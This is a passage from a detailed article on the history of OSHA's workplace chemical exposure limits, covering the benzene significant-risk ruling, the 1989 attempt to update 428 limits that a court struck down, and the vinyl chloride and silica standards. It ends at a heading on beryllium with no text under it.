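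An administrative law judge presides over the hearing and may let opponents cross-examine witnesses. Once OSHA issues the final rule, anyone adversely affected has 60 days to ask a court to review it. Courts generally uphold other agencies' regulations unless they are arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, but they look for substantial evidence to support OSHA's, a standard that experts told GAO was relatively high.

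OSHA did not have to meet any of these tests when it adopted the 1971 limits. Where ACGIH had based a value on a substance's resemblance to another chemical, OSHA could copy it without explanation. To replace that value today, OSHA would have to show that workers whose exposure stays within it face a significant risk. That is difficult when nobody has studied the substance much, so limits that had less evidence behind them may now be harder to change.

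Section 6(b) also makes the old limits harder to relax. An administration that wanted to double the toluene limit would have to publish a proposal, hear objections and defend its reasons in court.

### The benzene decision

The requirement to prove significant risk comes from a dispute over benzene, an ingredient of petrol and a raw material for many chemicals. OSHA wanted to cut the 1971 limit from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. It had evidence that benzene causes leukaemia, but the evidence did not show a safe level of exposure. OSHA's policy was to treat such a carcinogen as dangerous at any exposure and to set the limit as low as feasible, which it judged to be 1 ppm. It made no finding that exposure at 10 ppm posed a significant risk.

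The oil industry sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the new limit in 1978. The court held that OSHA had not shown the limit to be "reasonably necessary or appropriate", the words the act uses to define a standard. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), agreed with the result, but largely for other reasons. *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, a law journal comment on the case, calls the opinion "lengthy and confusing". No single line of reasoning won a majority of the justices.

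Justice Stevens wrote the leading opinion, which Chief Justice Burger and Justice Stewart joined in full and Justice Powell joined in most parts. Stevens started from the definition of a standard as something that provides "safe or healthful employment". He reasoned that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk, so before regulating, OSHA had to find that a workplace posed significant risks that a change in practices could remove or reduce. OSHA also bore the burden of proof, as whoever proposes a rule normally does. The evidence of leukaemia at 10 ppm was thin, and OSHA had not made the necessary finding, so the 1 ppm limit was struck down.

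Stevens illustrated significance with two examples. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly could not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour that was 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well think the risk significant and act to reduce it. Stevens did not say where between those figures the line fell. He did not intend the test to be a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions that favoured protection.

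Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* summarises the different objections that other justices raised in separate opinions. Powell would also have required the costs of a rule to bear a reasonable relation to its benefits. Rehnquist thought that Congress had given the Secretary of Labor too little guidance. The benzene case left the question of cost open. The following year, in a case about cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld OSHA's view that the act did not require it to weigh costs against benefits.

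OSHA turned the second of Stevens's illustrations into a working rule. It generally treats one extra death or serious illness per thousand workers, over a 45-year working life, as a clearly significant risk. The agency has acknowledged that the court did not require this benchmark, and in its formaldehyde rule it suggested that a risk approaching six in a million could be significant.

OSHA now has to work out whether the current limit for a chemical leaves a significant risk. Suppose a study finds ten extra deaths per thousand workers after a career at 50 ppm, and the current limit is 10 ppm. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, a career at 10 ppm causes two extra deaths per thousand, and a career at 1 ppm causes 0.2. The current limit would then leave a significant risk, so OSHA could justify lowering it. But if the chemical does no harm below 20 ppm, the current limit already prevents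 all of these deaths. Studies of workers at the current limit will rarely settle the question, because in a plant where 500 people spend their whole careers, a risk of one in a thousand amounts to half a death on average. OSHA therefore has to extrapolate from heavier exposures or from animals, and its opponents can attack the extrapolation.

OSHA eventually produced the proof for benzene. It restarted work on the rule in July 1983, published a proposal in December 1985 and issued a permanent rule in September 1987. The new limit was 1 ppm, the same figure the Supreme Court had rejected seven years earlier. The Court's decision delayed that limit by seven years, during which the legal maximum remained 10 ppm.

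### How long a new standard takes

GAO studied the 58 significant safety and health standards that OSHA issued from 1981 to 2010. It timed each one from the first public sign of work on it.

| Period | Standards issued | Average months from start to final rule | Average months from proposal to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 70 | 30 |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 | 50 |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 | 36 |
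| Whole period, including one standard in 2010 | 58 | 93 | 39 |

The standards took an average of 93 months, or seven years and nine months. The slowest, on scaffolds in construction, took 19 years. The fastest, OSHA's 1989 attempt to update its exposure limits all at once, took 15 months, and a court later threw it out. Health standards were somewhat quicker than safety standards, averaging about six years and four months, but they varied widely. OSHA took 2.4 years to issue a rule on ethylene oxide and 12.8 years to issue one on 1,3-butadiene, a chemical used to make synthetic rubber.

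Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) reported on a Senate hearing about these findings. At the hearing, auditors said OSHA took about 50% longer than EPA to approve new rules and at least twice as long as the Department of Transportation.

The legal requirements explain only part of the delay. The experts and officials GAO interviewed blamed the procedures that Congress and presidents had added since 1980, along with shifting priorities and demanding court review. But OSHA's pace did not slow steadily as requirements accumulated, and it was faster in the 2000s than in the 1990s. Congress or a court had set deadlines for nine of the 58 standards, and OSHA completed those in 55 months on average, about half the time it took for the rest. The comparison is imperfect because Congress exempted at least three of the nine from some procedures,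 but it suggests that OSHA could work considerably faster under a deadline.

Fear of losing in court may be another cause. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reported that several experts thought OSHA tried to make its standards impervious to lawsuits because it had lost in court before. Agency officials disagreed because "they know they're going to be sued, no matter what". The GAO official quoted in the article admitted that the auditors could not always tell why a standard had taken so long.

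GAO's average leaves out standards that OSHA never finished, so it understates the difficulty. After the 1989 update failed in court, the agency tried a much smaller batch of limits. In 1995 OSHA and its research adviser, NIOSH, identified 60 priority substances, then cut the list to 20. At a meeting the next year, almost everyone from industry and labour agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported OSHA's plan. The agency chose seven substances for detailed study and spent several years on site visits and risk estimates, but issued no rule. Workers' exposure to some of the seven had fallen in the meantime, and for others the feasibility analysis would have taken too much of the agency's resources.

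OSHA can quickly impose a temporary emergency standard, but it has not issued one since 1983. GAO found that the agency struggled to assemble the evidence the law requires even for these standards.

### Counting the limits that never moved

ACGIH kept revising its list while most of OSHA's limits stayed the same. Robinson, Paxman and Rappaport (1991) found in *Implications of OSHA's Reliance on TLVs in Developing the Air Contaminants Standard* that 234 TLVs were lower than the matching federal limits by 1987, and that another 168 substances had a TLV but no federal limit. OSHA had copied about 400 TLVs, so in less than two decades more than half of them had become less strict than ACGIH's current values. Over the same period, OSHA completed only 13 rules under section 6(b), covering 26 substances.

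Those 234 reductions are differences between two lists. They don't establish how many federal limits were unsafe, and ACGIH may have been wrong about some of the new values. But its committee now wanted lower limits for most of the substances whose limits OSHA had copied from it, which makes the 1971 limits hard to defend.

More recent counts differ slightly because they measure different things. Claims Journal (2014) reported that OSHA had not updated 95% of its limits since 1971. OSHA says on its website that since 1970 it has issued full standards with new exposure limits for 16 agents, and standards without a numerical limit for another 13 carcinogens. The 95% figure shows how rarely OSHA has acted, but it exaggerates the harm, because an unchanged limit isn't necessarily a bad one. Even ACGIH saw no reason to lower the limits for some substances.

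The frozen list also has gaps. In 2014 OSHA had limits for about 470 substances, while the chemical industry's trade association estimated that about 8,300 were in significant commercial use. Most of the limits are still based on research from the 1950s and 1960s and mainly concern immediate effects such as irritation, rather than the damage that years of low exposure can cause.

OSHA calls many of its limits inadequate and reports that many large companies have felt obliged to supplement the federal limits with their own guidelines. The 1971 limits therefore probably matter most in workplaces where the employer does only what the law requires.

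### A request for ideas in 2014

In October 2014 OSHA asked the public how it could manage chemical hazards better within the law as the courts had interpreted it. Change had plenty of support in principle. Members of the American Industrial Hygiene Association (AIHA), a professional body, had called updated limits their top policy priority in a 2012 survey, and the US Chamber of Commerce had backed an update in 2011.

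Some of OSHA's suggestions would have reduced the work needed to justify each limit. For instance, it could assess related chemicals in groups and use data on a well-studied member to fill gaps for the others. It could also focus its feasibility analysis on the industries with the highest exposures, on the theory that if they could comply, others could too.

Another approach would not use numerical limits for many substances. Under the British scheme that OSHA described, an employer looks up a chemical's hazard group, then considers how much of it the job uses and how easily it gets into the air. A chart then gives the control, which may be general ventilation, engineering controls at the source or complete containment. For the most difficult combinations, the employer must seek expert advice. A small firm can do this without air sampling, and regulators do not have to set a limit for every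 chemical. But OSHA worried that it could not write controls that were specific enough to enforce and still flexible enough for very different industries.

Experts interviewed by GAO had suggested changing the statute instead, so that OSHA could revise a group of outdated health standards together and use industry consensus standards as support. OSHA would then be borrowing from private bodies again, four decades after it first did so. Neither set of ideas has led to a general revision of the limits.

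### Respirators, not limits, in 2025 and 2026

OSHA's recent proposals on toxic substances mostly concern respirators. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate ten regulations for each new one. On 1 July 2025 OSHA published a large set of deregulatory proposals, including changes to its standards for 16 chemicals or groups of chemicals. *OSHA Announces Public Hearings this Summer for Over 20 Proposed Rules* (Watson, Vassalo et al., 2026) lists benzene, lead, asbestos, vinyl chloride and formaldehyde among them. For most substances, the main change would let employers use different types of respirator. A separate proposal would end compulsory medical evaluations for people who wear either of two common types, because OSHA found little evidence that the evaluations prevent harm.

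These proposals would leave the exposure limits unchanged. OSHA has 30 entries on the federal agenda of July 2026, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026), but neither that article nor AIHA's *Regulatory Agenda Previews OSHA Actions on Emergency Response, Substance-Specific Standards* (2026) mentions any plan to update the 1971 tables. J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025) reported that OSHA had also dropped its project on the blood lead level at which employers must take workers away from exposure.

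Deregulation also has to go through section 6(b), and it has been slow. After OSHA's advisory committee on construction recommended against several of the respirator changes, the agency reopened the record on 14 of them in July 2026. It scheduled public hearings starting 19 August, more than a year after the first proposals. In late October, Occupational Health & Safety's *Respiratory Protection in Transition* (2026) still described the change to medical evaluations as a proposal.

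EPA has also been setting requirements for some workplace chemicals under a different law, the Toxic Substances Control Act. In July 2026 a coalition of 75 business groups, led by the American Chemistry Council, objected to EPA and OSHA imposing different duties for the same substance in the same workplace. Occupational Health & Safety's *Coalition Urges Single Federal Standard for Chemical Safety* (2026) reported that the groups want a single federal standard. Their four main recommendations do not specify which agency's requirements would prevail in a conflict. If OSHA's did, a limit from 1971 could displace a newer and stricter one from EPA.

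## The 1989 attempt to update 428 limits at once

By 1987, according to Robinson and colleagues, the gap between OSHA's limits and ACGIH's current list had become an embarrassment to the agency. That spring John Pendergrass, then head of OSHA, started a project to update the 1971 limits together instead of one substance at a time. OSHA wrote that at the usual pace "it would take decades to review currently used chemicals" and it would never keep up with the new ones. Justia's text of *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA*, the 1992 court decision on the updated limits, quotes this reasoning.

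### ACGIH's list as the boundary

Charles Adkins, who directed health standards at OSHA, decided to work only from existing lists of recommended limits. The agency looked at several, including NIOSH's, and chose ACGIH's TLVs for 1987–88. OSHA included a substance in the rulemaking only if ACGIH recommended a limit where OSHA had none, or a stricter limit than OSHA's. ACGIH's choices therefore determined which chemicals OSHA considered and most of the limits it proposed.

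OSHA did this because it needed to limit the number of substances the rule covered, and because employers and safety professionals already knew the TLVs. It also maintained that no other list was readily available as a basis for so broad a rule.

NIOSH had no part in that choice, although its job was to advise OSHA. Richard Lemen, who ran NIOSH's standards division, asked to join the project in November 1987, but OSHA had already settled on the TLVs. In early 1988, OSHA sent NIOSH the proposed limits and gave it six weeks to comment.

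OSHA published the proposal on 7 June 1988. In *OSHA PEL Revision Proposal*, Grumbles (1988) sent a trade association's summary to safety directors at the chemical company Vista. According to the summary, OSHA expected the new limits to cost industry $900 million a year and save 500 lives. OSHA had proposed NIOSH's figure instead of ACGIH's in about 35 cases. The proposed change that mattered most to Vista was a cut in the ethylene dichloride limit from 50 ppm to 1 ppm.

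The public had 47 days to comment before a 13-day hearing, and participants could send further evidence and arguments until October. OSHA issued the final rule on 19 January 1989, little more than seven months after the proposal. OSHA's *Air Contaminants* (1993) gives the exact counts:

| Decision in the 1989 rule | Substances |
|---|---|
| Lowered an existing limit | 212 |
| Set a limit for a substance that had none | 164 |
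| Kept the existing limit | 51 |
| Raised the limit | 1 |
| Total | 428 |

OSHA raised only one limit, the average for carbon dioxide, from 5,000 to 10,000 ppm, and added a cap of 30,000 ppm on short exposures. The rulemaking did not cover another 168 substances in OSHA's tables, which kept their old limits.

OSHA's *Air Contaminants* (1989) required employers to meet the new limits from 1 September 1989, by any combination of methods, including respirators. It gave them until the end of 1992, or in some circumstances 1993, to comply through ventilation and other engineering controls wherever feasible.

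To move this fast, OSHA simplified its analysis. As it explained in 2014, for most substances it checked whether studies had found harm at concentrations the existing rules allowed, rather than calculating how many workers would fall ill at a given exposure. If studies had found harm, OSHA declared the risk significant and chose a lower limit, sometimes adding a safety factor to put the limit some way below the lowest level known to cause harm. The agency discussed more than 2,000 studies and surveyed 5,700 firms, its largest survey ever. It estimated that over 4.5 million workers were exposed above the new limits and the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year.

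### The limits NIOSH thought too weak

Robinson, Paxman and Rappaport tested the claim that OSHA had no alternative to ACGIH's list. They worked from the public record of the rulemaking, so all the evidence they used had been available to OSHA before it issued the rule. For each substance in dispute, they compared OSHA's final limit with the TLV and, where one existed, NIOSH's recommended limit (REL).

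They found 98 substances for which NIOSH had judged OSHA's limit insufficiently protective. OSHA's limit was identical to the TLV for 76 of these substances, stricter for 10 and weaker for 12. NIOSH had a numerical REL for 50 of the substances, and OSHA's limit was higher than the REL for every one. The median ratio of OSHA's limit to the REL was 2.5, but the mean was 71.4.

A few very large ratios account for the difference. For one type of PCB, a family of oily industrial chemicals, OSHA allowed 1 milligram per cubic metre of air, while NIOSH recommended a limit of 0.001 milligrams, a ratio of 1,000. Seven of the 50 substances had ratios of roughly 100 or more, which together make up about 3,300 of the total of about 3,570. Without those seven, the mean falls to around six. The median, or middle value, therefore better represents a typical disagreement.

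The mean of 71.4 is also a poor measure of how weak OSHA's new limits were, because it includes substances whose limits OSHA did not revise. Lemen (1988), in *NIOSH Testimony on Proposed Rule on Air Contaminants*, identified which of the disputed chemicals OSHA had left out of its proposal. They included six of the seven with the largest ratios and about 15 others from the list of 98. For those substances, NIOSH was objecting to old limits that OSHA had decided not to change. That is still a criticism of OSHA's approach, because OSHA had excluded from revision any existing limit that ACGIH did not want to tighten.

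NIOSH raised specific objections to some of the limits during the rulemaking. OSHA proposed to keep ACGIH's average limit of 400 ppm for ethyl ether, a solvent, although volunteers in a 1943 experiment had begun to complain of irritated noses at 200 ppm and found 300 ppm objectionable as working air. ACGIH had relied on workers developing a tolerance. Lemen also cited nickel carbonyl, a highly poisonous compound used in refining. A Canadian refinery sounded an alarm when the compound reached a fifth of the TLV.

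Robinson and colleagues also counted 42 substances for which NIOSH had recommended controls but OSHA proposed nothing, because ACGIH had no TLV for them. These substances included the most notorious form of dioxin, the pesticide Kepone, and anaesthetic gases such as nitrous oxide and halothane, which hospital staff can breathe at work. NIOSH asked OSHA to add all 42 to the rule or, failing that, to start work on them as soon as the rule was finished.

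### Whether OSHA had an alternative

OSHA could not simply have used NIOSH's list in place of ACGIH's. NIOSH's list had published numerical limits for 160 substances, and OSHA wanted to cover more than 400. Most of the RELs dated from the 1970s, and NIOSH considered some of them obsolete. NIOSH also based them on health alone, so OSHA would still have had to find out whether employers could meet them. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge these problems and do not argue that OSHA should have copied all the RELs.

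Their case is stronger if the alternative is a list assembled from several sources. OSHA had named nine other sources of limits in its notice, including the British, West German, Swedish and Japanese lists. Lemen added a Nordic expert group and told the hearing that all of these were "equal or superior" to the TLVs by OSHA's own criteria. He recommended that the agency build its own list from all of them. NIOSH's criteria documents, the long reports behind many of its RELs, also had an advantage over ACGIH's documentation because each normally went to more than ten outside reviewers and NIOSH did not rely on information it could not make public.

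OSHA made little use of this. Only 14 of the 428 final limits matched an REL. For 15 substances, OSHA proposed a limit that NIOSH accepted, then adopted a different one that NIOSH objected to. Lemen's staff also found that nearly three-quarters of the references in the proposal were from before 1980, although the proposal was meant to bring old limits up to date.

One supporting argument in Robinson and colleagues' paper is wrong because it treats all 104 TLVs in Castleman and Ziem's count as resting on unpublished claims alone. NIOSH was also much less hostile to the rule than the 98 objections suggest. It agreed with 277 of the proposed limits and strongly supported the rulemaking, arguing that even imperfect new limits would be a significant advance for workers.

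OSHA wanted to cover many substances quickly, so starting from the ACGIH list was defensible. Leaving out dioxin because ACGIH had not evaluated it is much harder to defend, since NIOSH had identified only 42 such substances and adding them would have enlarged the rule by about a tenth.

### Unions and industry against the same rule

Much of industry and organised labour welcomed the update, but some companies and unions objected to parts of it and sued in several federal appeals courts. The cases were combined in the Eleventh Circuit, in Atlanta. The industry challengers included steelmakers, mining companies, corn refiners and dry cleaners. The AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, was on the other side of the argument.

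Both camps objected to how OSHA had dealt with so many substances at once. Industry argued that the agency had relied on sweeping findings, lumped together unrelated chemicals and left too little time for comment. The AFL-CIO argued that the same shortcuts had made the limits systematically too weak. It also objected to the use of the TLV list to decide which chemicals to cover, the lack of any requirement to monitor workers' exposure, and the four years OSHA gave employers to install engineering controls. *Toxic Decision* (Knaus, 1992) quotes the AFL-CIO's safety director, Peg Seminario, as saying that OSHA had given each chemical "the same emphasis and energy" regardless of how toxic it was or how many people it affected.

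The court ruled on 7 July 1992 and sided with OSHA on several points the agency might have expected to lose. It held that OSHA could cover hundreds of substances in one rule, that the ACGIH list was "a rational choice" for selecting them, and that OSHA could rely on ACGIH as it would on any expert consultant. It also accepted OSHA's view that irritation could be serious enough to count as material harm, which industry had disputed.

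But the court held that every limit had to "stand independently", so OSHA had to meet the tests from the benzene case for each of the 428 substances. It had to give some estimate or explanation of the risk at existing exposures and show why the new limit was the right response, though it did not need precise death counts.

OSHA had not done so for most of the substances. The limit for bismuth telluride seemed to rest on a single study, in which animals showed almost no effects at several times the permitted concentration. OSHA had cited no studies for aluminium welding fumes or vegetable oil mist. It said it had chosen safety factors case by case, but did not explain how. When OSHA protested that no mathematical models existed for most chemicals that do not cause cancer, the court pointed out that the agency had estimated such risks before, for lead and cotton dust.

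Other limits were open to the opposite objection, that they were too lax. OSHA estimated that exposure to vinyl bromide at the new limit over a working life would cause 40 extra deaths per thousand workers, 40 times the level it treats as clearly significant. The agency's only explanation was that a rule of this size left no time for detailed analysis. It did not argue that a stricter limit was infeasible.

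Perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, shows how the method failed both workers and industry. OSHA cut its limit to 25 ppm, although it estimated 6.4 extra deaths per thousand workers even at 10 ppm. It claimed that lower exposures were not feasible but offered no evidence. To show that dry cleaners could afford 25 ppm, it compared their costs with the profits and sales of the whole personal services sector, which included barbers, funeral services and photography studios. The dry cleaners said the true economic impact was more than ten times OSHA's estimate. OSHA did no feasibility analysis for factories that used the solvent to remove grease from metal. The court could not tell whether the limit was too strict for industry or too lax for workers.

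OSHA's reliance on ACGIH contributed to these gaps. About 90% of the final limits were identical to the TLVs, and the court could not determine whether OSHA had read the underlying studies or only ACGIH's summaries. In the introduction to its 1987 list, ACGIH explained that some values protected health while others mainly prevented irritation or nuisance. ACGIH had no reason to produce the findings on risk and feasibility that the OSH Act requires, so OSHA had to produce them itself. A list from NIOSH would have given OSHA more evidence on health, but OSHA would still have had to make the feasibility findings.

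### Why the whole rule fell

The court threw out all 428 limits, although only 23 had been challenged individually. It called the substances it had discussed "merely examples" of a fault in the entire rule. Because OSHA had used the same broad method throughout, the judges saw no need to rule on the individual challenges.

Seminario thought the reasoning was sound but called the outcome "extreme and unfortunate". She would have preferred to send the disputed limits back to OSHA and leave in force the other 400 or so, which nobody had challenged individually. But both industry and the AFL-CIO had challenged the procedure behind the whole rule, so the court was ruling on an argument the parties had raised. In their written opinion, the judges did not weigh the option Seminario described or what workers would lose while OSHA tried again.

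The judges accepted that a detailed analysis of 428 substances might have been impossible in the time OSHA had allowed, and that updating the limits all at once might have been the only practical way to make a badly needed revision. But section 6(b) contained no exception for convenience, and the court told OSHA to ask Congress for one. A Senate bill then pending would have required the agency to update its exposure limits every three years on NIOSH's advice. According to Knaus, the bill did not directly address the problem the court had identified.

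### How the 1971 limits came back

OSHA kept the old limits in the regulations when it issued the 1989 rule. It printed them beside the new ones in columns headed "Transitional limits", because employers still had to meet them with engineering controls while they prepared for the stricter limits. OSHA also included a clause keeping the transitional limits in effect if a court struck down the new ones.

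At OSHA's request, the court delayed putting its decision into effect while the government considered an appeal. In October 1992 the judges refused to rehear the case. The government decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court, and the deadline passed on 22 March 1993. The next day OSHA's inspectors stopped enforcing the 1989 limits, and the legal maximum for toluene returned from 100 ppm to 200 ppm.

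In June, OSHA deleted the new limits from the regulations. It held no public consultation because it was only carrying out a court order. In the notice announcing the deletion, OSHA stated that many of the limits it would now enforce were out of date and did not protect workers sufficiently.

In 1971, OSHA had copied ACGIH's values without a hearing or any estimate of risk. In 1989 it took most of its figures from a later edition of the same list, but this time it had to defend them. The court struck down the new limits, although more work had gone into them, and the 1971 limits returned without anyone having to justify them. Private authorship cannot explain the difference, because most of the figures in both sets came from ACGIH. The 1971 limits survived because the law required far more proof to replace them than OSHA had needed to adopt them.

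A few of the 1989 limits stayed in force after the decision. OSHA had settled its dispute over grain dust with the AFL-CIO and the grain industry, and the court let that agreement stand, which kept the new limit of 10 milligrams per cubic metre. The ruling also did not directly bind the 25 states and territories that ran their own workplace safety programmes. Some continued to enforce the 1989 limits or equivalents, while others had laws that required them to return to the old limits when OSHA did.

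## Limits that were lowered: vinyl chloride, silica, beryllium and California's own list

After the 1989 rule collapsed, OSHA went back to replacing limits one at a time, as it had since the 1970s. It has completed few of these replacements. One took less than nine months, and others took more than 40 years.

| | Limit inherited in 1971 | Replacement | What prompted it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
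| Vinyl chloride | Ceiling of 500 ppm | Average of 1 ppm, with a 5 ppm cap on short exposures (1974) | Deaths from a rare cancer at one factory | Under 9 months from the company's report |
| Silica (quartz) | A formula, giving about 100 micrograms per cubic metre for pure quartz in general industry | 50 micrograms (2016) | No single event | 42 years from NIOSH's recommendation |
| Beryllium | 2 micrograms per cubic metre | 0.2 micrograms (2017) | Lung disease below the old limit, then a joint proposal from a producer and a union | 5 years from the joint proposal, 41 from OSHA's first attempt |

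### Vinyl chloride before 1974

Vinyl chloride is the gas used to make PVC plastic. Its 1971 limit matched a figure that the industry's trade body, the Manufacturing Chemists Association, had used since 1954. *Vinyl chloride*, by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues, traces what companies knew about the gas, largely through internal documents that two historians had collected. One co-author, Castleman, is a long-standing critic of the TLVs, but the chapter quotes the companies' letters and minutes at length.

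In 1959 a consultant to Union Carbide noted that the 500 ppm limit for vinyl chloride was based on a single guinea pig study from the 1930s. That year V.K. Rowe, a Dow toxicologist who later joined ACGIH's committee, wrote to the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich that 500 ppm would cause "appreciable injury" to full-time workers. Dow published its animal results in 1961, and its toxicologists recommended a limit of 50 ppm. ACGIH considered that figure but set it aside after meeting the companies in 1966. It lowered its limit to 200 ppm in 1971, too late to affect the federal list.

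In 1964 John Creech, a doctor who examined Goodrich employees, found four with acroosteolysis, a rare and painful disease that destroys the bones of the fingers. Goodrich's medical director asked a doctor at another plant to look for more cases "as quietly as possible". The trade association paid University of Michigan researchers to study the disease. In 1969 they reported that the 500 ppm limit might not protect workers and recommended enough ventilation to keep exposure below 50 ppm. The association's health committee voted seven to three against accepting the report as written. The version published in 1971 left out the warning about the limit and described the cause of the disease as unknown.

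By 1972 Cesare Maltoni, working in Italy and partly funded by European manufacturers, had found liver and kidney cancers in animals that breathed vinyl chloride at 250 ppm, half the American limit. American companies learned of the results that year after signing a confidentiality agreement. When NIOSH asked the public for information on vinyl chloride in January 1973, the trade association sent in the text of a warning label.

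According to a letter that NIOSH's director, Marcus Key, published the following year, company representatives told NIOSH at a meeting that July about several tumours in an unfinished animal study, but did not mention liver cancer or Maltoni's name. Maltoni had presented early results at a conference in Bologna that April, but regulators do not seem to have noticed.

### From three deaths to a new limit

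Creech then recognised a second pattern. Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* describes three men who had worked at Goodrich's PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, and died between September 1971 and December 1973. The youngest was 37. All three had angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer that only 20 or 30 Americans developed each year. Goodrich reported the deaths to NIOSH on 22 January 1974.

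The connection was detectable because the disease is rare. Three extra lung cancer deaths among several hundred workers would have been very hard to distinguish from chance, and OSHA might have kept enforcing the 500 ppm limit for years.

OSHA's *Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974), the notice announcing the final rule, reports that the agency held a hearing in February, where Maltoni presented his findings, and imposed an emergency ceiling of 50 ppm on 5 April. Ten days later, researchers working for the trade association reported that 2 of 200 mice exposed to 50 ppm had developed the same liver cancer within about seven months. In May OSHA proposed allowing "no detectable level" of the gas, as measured by instruments sensitive to 1 ppm.

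Once OSHA issues an emergency standard, the OSH Act gives it six months to issue a permanent one. OSHA hurried to hold hearings in that time and published the final rule on 4 October, a day before the deadline. The rule limited vinyl chloride to an average of 1 ppm over a shift and a cap of 5 ppm over any 15 minutes. The old limit was a ceiling, and the new short-term cap was a hundredth of it. The shift average had no earlier equivalent, but accounts of the case often compare it with the old ceiling and describe a 500-fold reduction.

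OSHA acknowledged that it did not know whether any exposure was safe or exactly how far producers could reduce it. It decided not to wait for certainty "because lives of employees are at stake". More than 95% of the employees at risk worked for firms that shaped finished PVC into products, and most of those firms could already meet 1 ppm. The dispute was about the plants that made the gas and the raw plastic. OSHA's consultant had concluded that these plants could not stay below 1 ppm with existing technology. OSHA expected them to meet the limit eventually, for most jobs and most of the time, and pointed out that Goodrich had cut average exposure at several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm within months.

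The plastics industry sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the rule in January 1975. The court rejected the argument that 1 ppm was technologically unachievable, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Society of the Plastics Indus. v. OSHA* (1975) records.

### What the forecasts of ruin meant

At the summer hearings, the plastics industry proposed a ceiling of 25 ppm and a maximum average of 10 ppm for PVC plants, to take effect in October 1976. It predicted that a shutdown would eliminate 2.2 million jobs and as much as $90 billion in production (Rolman 1974, *Vinyl Chloride Costs On Safety Seen High*). The president of the rubber workers' union supported the strict limit anyway, telling the hearing that the union's members had both their jobs and their lives at risk.

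Soffritti and colleagues compare the $90 billion with an actual compliance cost of $278 million, a difference of more than 300 times, but the two figures measure different things. According to *Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened*, a trade magazine's report from August 1974, the industry's consultants had modelled an immediate shutdown of every PVC resin plant in the country, with almost no substitutes available, and estimated the yearly production that other industries would then lose. Their mistake was assuming that the plants would have to close.

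A fairer test uses the estimate by OSHA's consultant that compliance would cost about $1 billion. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study for Congress, found that the industry spent between $228 million and $278 million, about a quarter of the estimate. Even this comparison is approximate because, according to *Applying Cost-Benefit Analysis to Past Decisions* (Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey, 2004), the consultant never estimated the cost of the 1 ppm limit itself, and the $1 billion was probably a one-off total rather than an annual cost.

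The affected plants complied within 18 months by reducing leaks, improving ventilation and automating some of the work. Within a year a company had also commercialised a new process for stripping leftover vinyl chloride out of the plastic, which nobody had foreseen during the rulemaking.

OSHA took a similar approach to lead in 1978, but it failed. It cut the limit from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre and gave the smelters that recycle old batteries five years to rebuild or adopt new technology. The Office of Technology Assessment found that most of them had instead relied on respirators and better hygiene. In 1994 lead levels in the air at most of these plants still exceeded even the old limit. Lowering a legal limit therefore does not guarantee cleaner air, and vinyl chloride is an unusually successful case.

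OSHA was also fortunate to issue the rule almost six years before the Supreme Court's benzene decision, when the agency did not yet have to formally find a significant risk. The rule might well have passed that test, because the workers had developed cancer under the existing limit. A strict comparison of costs and benefits would have been a bigger obstacle. To justify its cost, the rule would have had to prevent about 110 deaths a year, while OSHA knew of 13 confirmed cases in total. Ackerman and colleagues calculate the figure of 110 using an annual cost of about $200 million and a value per life that federal regulators adopted in the 1990s.

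### Silica: the same number, 42 years later

Crystalline silica, most commonly quartz, is in sand, stone and concrete. People who cut, drill or blast these materials breathe in fine particles that scar the lungs (silicosis) and can cause lung cancer. The hazard was already known in 1971. ISHN's *OSHA announces final rule on respirable silica dust exposure* (2016) quotes OSHA as saying that a Labor Secretary had called silica dust deadly more than 80 years before the agency issued its new rule that year.

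OSHA inherited a formula for silica instead of a single number. For general industry, the limit on fine dust in milligrams per cubic metre was:

10 ÷ (percentage of quartz in the dust + 2)

The more quartz the dust contained, the less of it an employer could allow. For pure quartz, the limit was 10 ÷ 102 milligrams, or about 98 micrograms. For dust that was 20% quartz, the limit was about 0.45 milligrams of dust, containing 91 micrograms of quartz. Construction and shipyards had a different formula, which OSHA estimated allowed about 250 micrograms of silica. It was based on counting particles under a microscope, a method that laboratories had largely abandoned.

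NIOSH recommended a silica limit of 50 micrograms in 1974, and OSHA announced that year that it was considering a new standard. It did not publish a proposal until September 2013, after a small-business review in 2003 and more than two years of White House review starting in 2011. The final rule, issued in March 2016, set the limit at 50 micrograms, the figure NIOSH had recommended in 1974 (Safety+Health, *OSHA releases long-awaited final rule on silica*).

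The limit fell by about half in most of general industry and by about four-fifths in construction. For dust with less than 2% quartz, the old formula allowed slightly less than 50 micrograms of quartz. But the new rule also requires employers to assess exposure, control dust and offer medical checks.

OSHA expected the silica rule to prevent 642 deaths a year at an annual cost of just over $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace*. Employers and unions both challenged it in court, as they had the 1989 rule, but the judges upheld this one in December 2017. OSHA had to satisfy the same legal tests in both cases. It failed them when it regulated 428 substances at once, and passed when it regulated silica alone after years of analysis. Stricter limits were still possible under the courts' tests, but each one required a lot of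 work.

OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica* (2016) includes the earlier formula because it still applies to work that the new standards do not cover, such as processing absorbent clays.

### Beryllium: a stricter rule that industry helped to write

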